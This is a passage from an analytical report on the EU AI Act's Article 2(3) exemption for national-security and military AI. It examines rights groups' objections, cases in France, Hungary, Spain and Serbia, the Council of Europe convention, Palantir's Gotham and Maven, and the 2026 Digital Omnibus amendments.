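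Lawmakers reply in Recital 24 that public international law is the better framework for military AI. In armed conflict, international humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. It also requires EU states to check that new weapons are legal before using them. The AI Act has no comparable rules on targeting. Its requirements for data quality and documentation might make a targeting system more reliable, but they could not determine whether a particular attack is lawful. ECNL broadly agreed in 2022 that international law was the better framework, although it wanted the recital to name human rights law as well.

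Humanitarian law is a much weaker answer for recruitment software or for face recognition at a peacetime border, because most of its rules apply only during armed conflict. Fanucci and Connolly make a related criticism, that the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on humanitarian law and neglected human rights. By then, the talks had run for nearly ten years without producing a treaty.

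The paper also argues that separate national rules would not work, because Europe's defence policies are closely connected and must take account of the United States, China and Russia. A defence ministry could use the same point to argue that EU rules would restrain European armies but not their rivals. That objection has some force for weapons and battlefield intelligence, but very little for software that sorts CVs.

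The limits of "military purposes" are also unclear. In 2022 ECNL asked whether the exemption would cover soldiers who use face and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission, or civilian staff who use it on an EU defence mission. Recital 24 now treats humanitarian use as outside the exemption, but it does not mention peacekeeping. ECNL proposed exempting only military operations "under the exclusive remit" of the EU's common foreign and security policy. Read literally, that would have brought a national army's own operations under the AI Act. Few governments would have accepted this, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 4(2).

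## What has happened since the Act was adopted?

Within a week of the December 2023 deal, before the final text was public, Access Now called the national-security exemption a "dangerous loophole" in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023). It feared that governments would exempt themselves from the rules for any activity they considered relevant to national security. When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the group said in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the exemption was now broader than the EU treaties allow.

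The most specific predictions came on 3 April 2024, in the joint analysis that Amnesty International published for the coalition and in the article by Day and colleagues. Both warned that governments could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance without carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment or showing that the software was accurate. The public would have no clear way to check whether a claimed threat was real. The groups also thought the EU was setting a bad example abroad, and pointed to a similar exemption in the Council of Europe's new convention on AI.

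Day and colleagues expected the most trouble in countries where the rule of law was already weak. They named France and Hungary as places where governments had used national security to restrict freedom of assembly and widen police surveillance.

Amnesty contributed to the joint analysis, but its own short statement on Parliament's vote, *EU* (2024), mentions neither the national-security nor the military exemption. It criticises lawmakers for putting industry and the police before people's rights, allowing exports of abusive AI and failing to protect migrants equally. Amnesty's objections to the exemption are in the texts it wrote with other groups.

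### Why there is little evidence yet

The prediction about untested software cannot meaningfully come true before 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require the police to buy tested and documented software either, so the exemption gives an intelligence service no extra freedom to buy untested software. For now, the exemption matters mainly for the Act's bans, which already apply.

Secrecy is a more lasting problem. An agency that relies on Article 2(3) does not have to tell anyone, and Prabu and Wisniak acknowledge that governments often classify their national-security AI. In February 2026 they collected cases from France, Hungary, Spain and Serbia. No government publicly relied on Article 2(3) in any of these cases, and no case in which one did seems to have come to light since. This is weak evidence that governments are not using the exemption, because the public would not normally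 know if they were.

### France

France has the clearest example of the kind of system the exemption protects. Since 2015, French law has let the authorities look for possible terrorists by running algorithms over large collections of metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when. According to Prabu and Wisniak, the authorities have since extended this to websites, messaging apps and web searches. A 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference, a threat that the French parliament's intelligence committee called "omnipresent and lasting".

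The French government openly justifies these programmes on national security grounds. If its intelligence services use the software only for national security, Article 2(3) excludes it from the AI Act. But the first programme is nine years older than the Act, so the exemption cannot have caused it. At most, the exemption kept new EU rules from applying to it.

It is unclear which rules those would be today. The closest is the ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person. It might cover an algorithm that flags strangers based on their browsing alone, but probably not one that helps an analyst assess a suspect when there is already evidence against them. The details of the French algorithms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption currently frees them from any rule.

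Two other French programmes in the article are weaker examples. Since 2016, the authorities have used software from the French company Idemia to flag air passengers with suspicious routes or payment methods. An EU directive governs this screening and forbids the algorithms from considering protected characteristics such as ethnicity, although Prabu and Wisniak rightly note that biased training data can have a similar effect. The directive covers serious crime as well as terrorism, so France would struggle to argue that the screening software serves national security exclusively.

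The other programme used AI cameras to detect "abnormal behavior" in crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics. The government justified the cameras on grounds of public security, not national security. Prabu and Wisniak write that the AI Act prohibits such a system, but the Act's bans did not apply until months after the Games. Day and colleagues, writing partly for the same organisation, had cited the Olympic system as an example of what the Act still allows police to do.

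### Hungary

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament changed three laws to stop Pride marches. The police could now ban gatherings that portray homosexuality, and people who attended a banned march risked heavy fines. The police could also use face recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence. Hungarian media reported that this might include littering and traffic offences (Euronews, 2025).

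The government said its aim was to protect children. Prabu and Wisniak confirm that it had not invoked the national-security exemption by the time they wrote, so the AI Act applied. AlgorithmWatch argued that the police would break the Act by using live face recognition at Pride, because the Act allows such use only for certain aims, and punishing a petty offence is not one of them.

Whether Hungary broke the ban depends on whether the police identified people live or from recordings, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Euronews describes a process in which the police send a request and an algorithm searches a database for matches. That sounds like identification after the event, which the Act does not ban. The Act's duties for that kind of use do not apply yet, so the police may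 have had no obligations under it. Prabu and Wisniak treat the system as live, but say only that it "may be" a breach.

In September 2025, shortly before a Pride march in the city of Pécs, ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings, the procedure for a breach of EU law, against Hungary (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). They were still calling for this in February 2026.

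Hungarian voters then changed the situation more than EU enforcement had. Viktor Orbán, the prime minister whose party had passed the laws, lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar. That month, the Court of Justice ruled against the provision of Hungary's child-protection law on which the Pride ban depended. In June, the police let Budapest Pride go ahead. Vatai (2026), in *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”*, pointed out that they did so under the same legislation they had used to ban it a year earlier.

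Civil-society groups did not want to depend on the goodwill of the police. According to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), Amnesty's Hungarian section, the Civil Liberties Union and four other organisations asked the government to repeal the ban, restore the old limits on face recognition and consult the public on how serious an offence must be to justify the technology. Magyar had already told RTL, in *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), that the government would change the law if civil groups thought it necessary.

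On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child-protection law (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*, 2026). The police had based their bans on those provisions. The power to use face recognition for petty offences is in a separate law and does not depend on them. It is unclear whether parliament has removed that power too.

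The government of Hungary, one of the two countries Day and colleagues had singled out, did use surveillance technology against peaceful marchers, but it relied on ordinary police laws, not the exemption. Prabu and Wisniak say a government could "easily" justify the same practice on national-security grounds. That claim would be hard to defend in court, since a Pride march falls far short of the Court's standard of seriously destabilising a country, but it would be much easier to use in practice because it would stand until somebody successfully challenged it.

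### Spain and Serbia

The Spanish case shows how long such a challenge can take. In 2017, Spain introduced BOSCO, a program that decides who receives help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish civil-society organisation, asked for its source code in 2018. The government refused, citing national security. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered the government to give Civio access.

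The BOSCO dispute was about access to information and began before the AI Act existed. The Act would not have exempted BOSCO, because nobody could plausibly say that a program for electricity subsidies serves national security exclusively. BOSCO may not even have counted as AI under the Act, which requires a system to infer how to produce its results. A program that only checks applicants against fixed rules does not do that.

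BOSCO is still useful evidence on the groups' complaint that nobody can check a government's national-security claim. Overturning the Spanish government's very weak claim took seven years and a ruling from the country's highest court. Civio also knew that the program existed and what it did, which people under secret surveillance usually would not.

In Serbia, a 2021 law introduced automated decisions into the welfare system, and critics warned that it could discriminate against Roma. The country's equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm, but the government refused on grounds of national security.

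Serbia is not an EU member, however, so the AI Act does not govern how it runs its welfare system. Prabu and Wisniak present the case as a sign of how EU governments might abuse Article 2(3), which is a reasonable worry but an indirect inference. They also mention that Serbia bought face-recognition software from the Swedish company Griffeye and could cite national security to justify using it for mass surveillance. That sale raises a different problem, which the coalition complained about in its joint analysis. The Act does not stop EU companies from exporting systems that it bans at home, and removing the national-security exemption would not change that.

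### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The convention is also open to countries outside Europe. Under Article 3(2), states need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international human rights law. Another clause excludes national defence from the convention.

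This exemption is broader than the AI Act's in one way, because a state can use it for a system that also serves other purposes. In another, it is better for the people affected, because the drafters tied it expressly to human rights law, which Article 2(3) does not mention. That condition adds little in practice, since human rights treaties already bind the same governments, but it makes it harder for a government to present the exemption as permission.

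Day and colleagues write that the AI Act "tipped the scales" in favour of the convention's exemption. The timing fits, because negotiators finished the convention about three months after the EU deal. But the United States and other countries outside Europe also took part in the talks, and they had their own security services to protect. Fanucci and Connolly were already campaigning against exemptions in both texts in August 2023, before the EU had decided on its own. The EU's choice probably made the convention's exemption easier to agree on, but there is little evidence that the convention would otherwise have had none.

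### Palantir and Maven

In *Enforcement spotlight* (spring 2026), the think tank Centre for Future Generations looked at software that European agencies already use. It argues that Article 2(3) creates a "double blind spot", one for national security and one for military AI, and that the American company Palantir can work in both without meaningful EU oversight.

The Centre's national-security example is Gotham, Palantir's platform for combining and searching large amounts of data. The Centre lists French intelligence, German state police forces, Europol and Frontex as users, and says the AI Act does not apply when these agencies invoke national security.

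That argument is convincing only for French intelligence. The German forces mostly do ordinary police work, and under the Commission's guidelines, the Act covers Europol and Frontex. Gotham is also a dual-use system, because Palantir sells it to both police and intelligence services. Where Gotham's functions count as high-risk, Palantir will have to meet the Act's technical requirements even though it also has intelligence customers.

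Palantir will not have to meet the new requirements soon. The grace period for existing systems runs until August 2030 for those intended for public authorities, and it also lets a vendor keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the requirements. The Centre is therefore right that Palantir faces little oversight under the AI Act at present, but for the police and the EU agencies the main reason is this grace period.

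Its military example is Maven, a Palantir system that helps armed forces find and select targets. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and the Centre reports that EU members now use it. The military exemption plainly applies to this use. The Centre wrote after American forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. It said investigations pointed to human failure rather than AI, but the Pentagon had confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in Iran. More than 120 members of Congress had demanded to know what part AI played in choosing targets.

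The AI Act could not have governed an American strike in Iran, and it would do little to regulate targeting even by European forces. The gap the Centre identifies in international law is more serious. That law applies to such attacks but has no specific rules for decisions that software speeds up. Attempts to write such rules have not gone well. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, down from about 60 at the previous summit in 2024. The United States and China did not endorse the 2026 document.

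The Centre makes a stronger argument against leaving each European country to set its own rules for military AI. Governments defend the military exemption by saying that defence is a national matter, but they increasingly develop and buy military AI together, through the European Defence Fund and NATO. When several countries share a system, it makes less sense for each to supervise it alone.

### The 2026 amendments

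The EU had an opportunity to revisit Article 2(3) in 2026, when it amended the AI Act to simplify it. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties on high-risk systems. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The Omnibus did not change the exemption in Article 2(3). It amended the parts of Article 2 on data protection and on products with their own safety laws, and added a paragraph that lets the Commission remove duties that duplicate those in other product laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the whole Act, shows the exemption as lawmakers adopted it in 2024. The Omnibus also bans AI that generates sexual images of identifiable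 people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. Like the older bans, the new bans do not apply to systems that Article 2(3) excludes.

Rights groups fought the Omnibus mainly to preserve the Act's existing protections. Digital Watch's *Civil society urges stronger EU AI Act protections* summarises the objections of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, and more than 40 other organisations. They said the changes would weaken safeguards for high-risk systems, including biometric identification, and criticised the Commission for skipping an impact assessment and a public consultation. The summary does not mention the national-security exemption. The Centre for Future Generations had correctly predicted that lawmakers focused on simplification would not extend the Act to security or defence.

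### Stricter national rules

Article 2(3) leaves national-security AI to the member states, so the Act does not stop a government from regulating its own intelligence services more strictly without waiting for the EU. Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian organisation affiliated with EDRi, proposed this in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (November 2025). Slovenia's government had added the national-security exemption to the draft Act in 2021.

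The organisation's main concern is that if the police can cite national security to watch demonstrations with AI, people may stay at home even if the police never do so. It therefore wants Slovenia to define narrowly when AI serves national security and to separate this clearly from criminal investigations. It also asks for stricter rules on AI in policing and migration, and for a clear authorisation procedure before the police identify people from recordings.

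Its boldest proposal is a public register of every AI system in the public sector, including those used for national security. The state would also need an internal system to monitor them and suspend any that violated fundamental rights.

A narrow legal definition would help most when one investigation could count as either policing or national security. It would give a Slovenian court a more specific standard to apply than the Court of Justice's general one. A public register is less realistic, because an intelligence service will not publish a list of its tools, and a good list could help the people it is watching. A confidential register open to judges or a parliamentary committee would meet that objection and still let somebody outside the service see what it uses.
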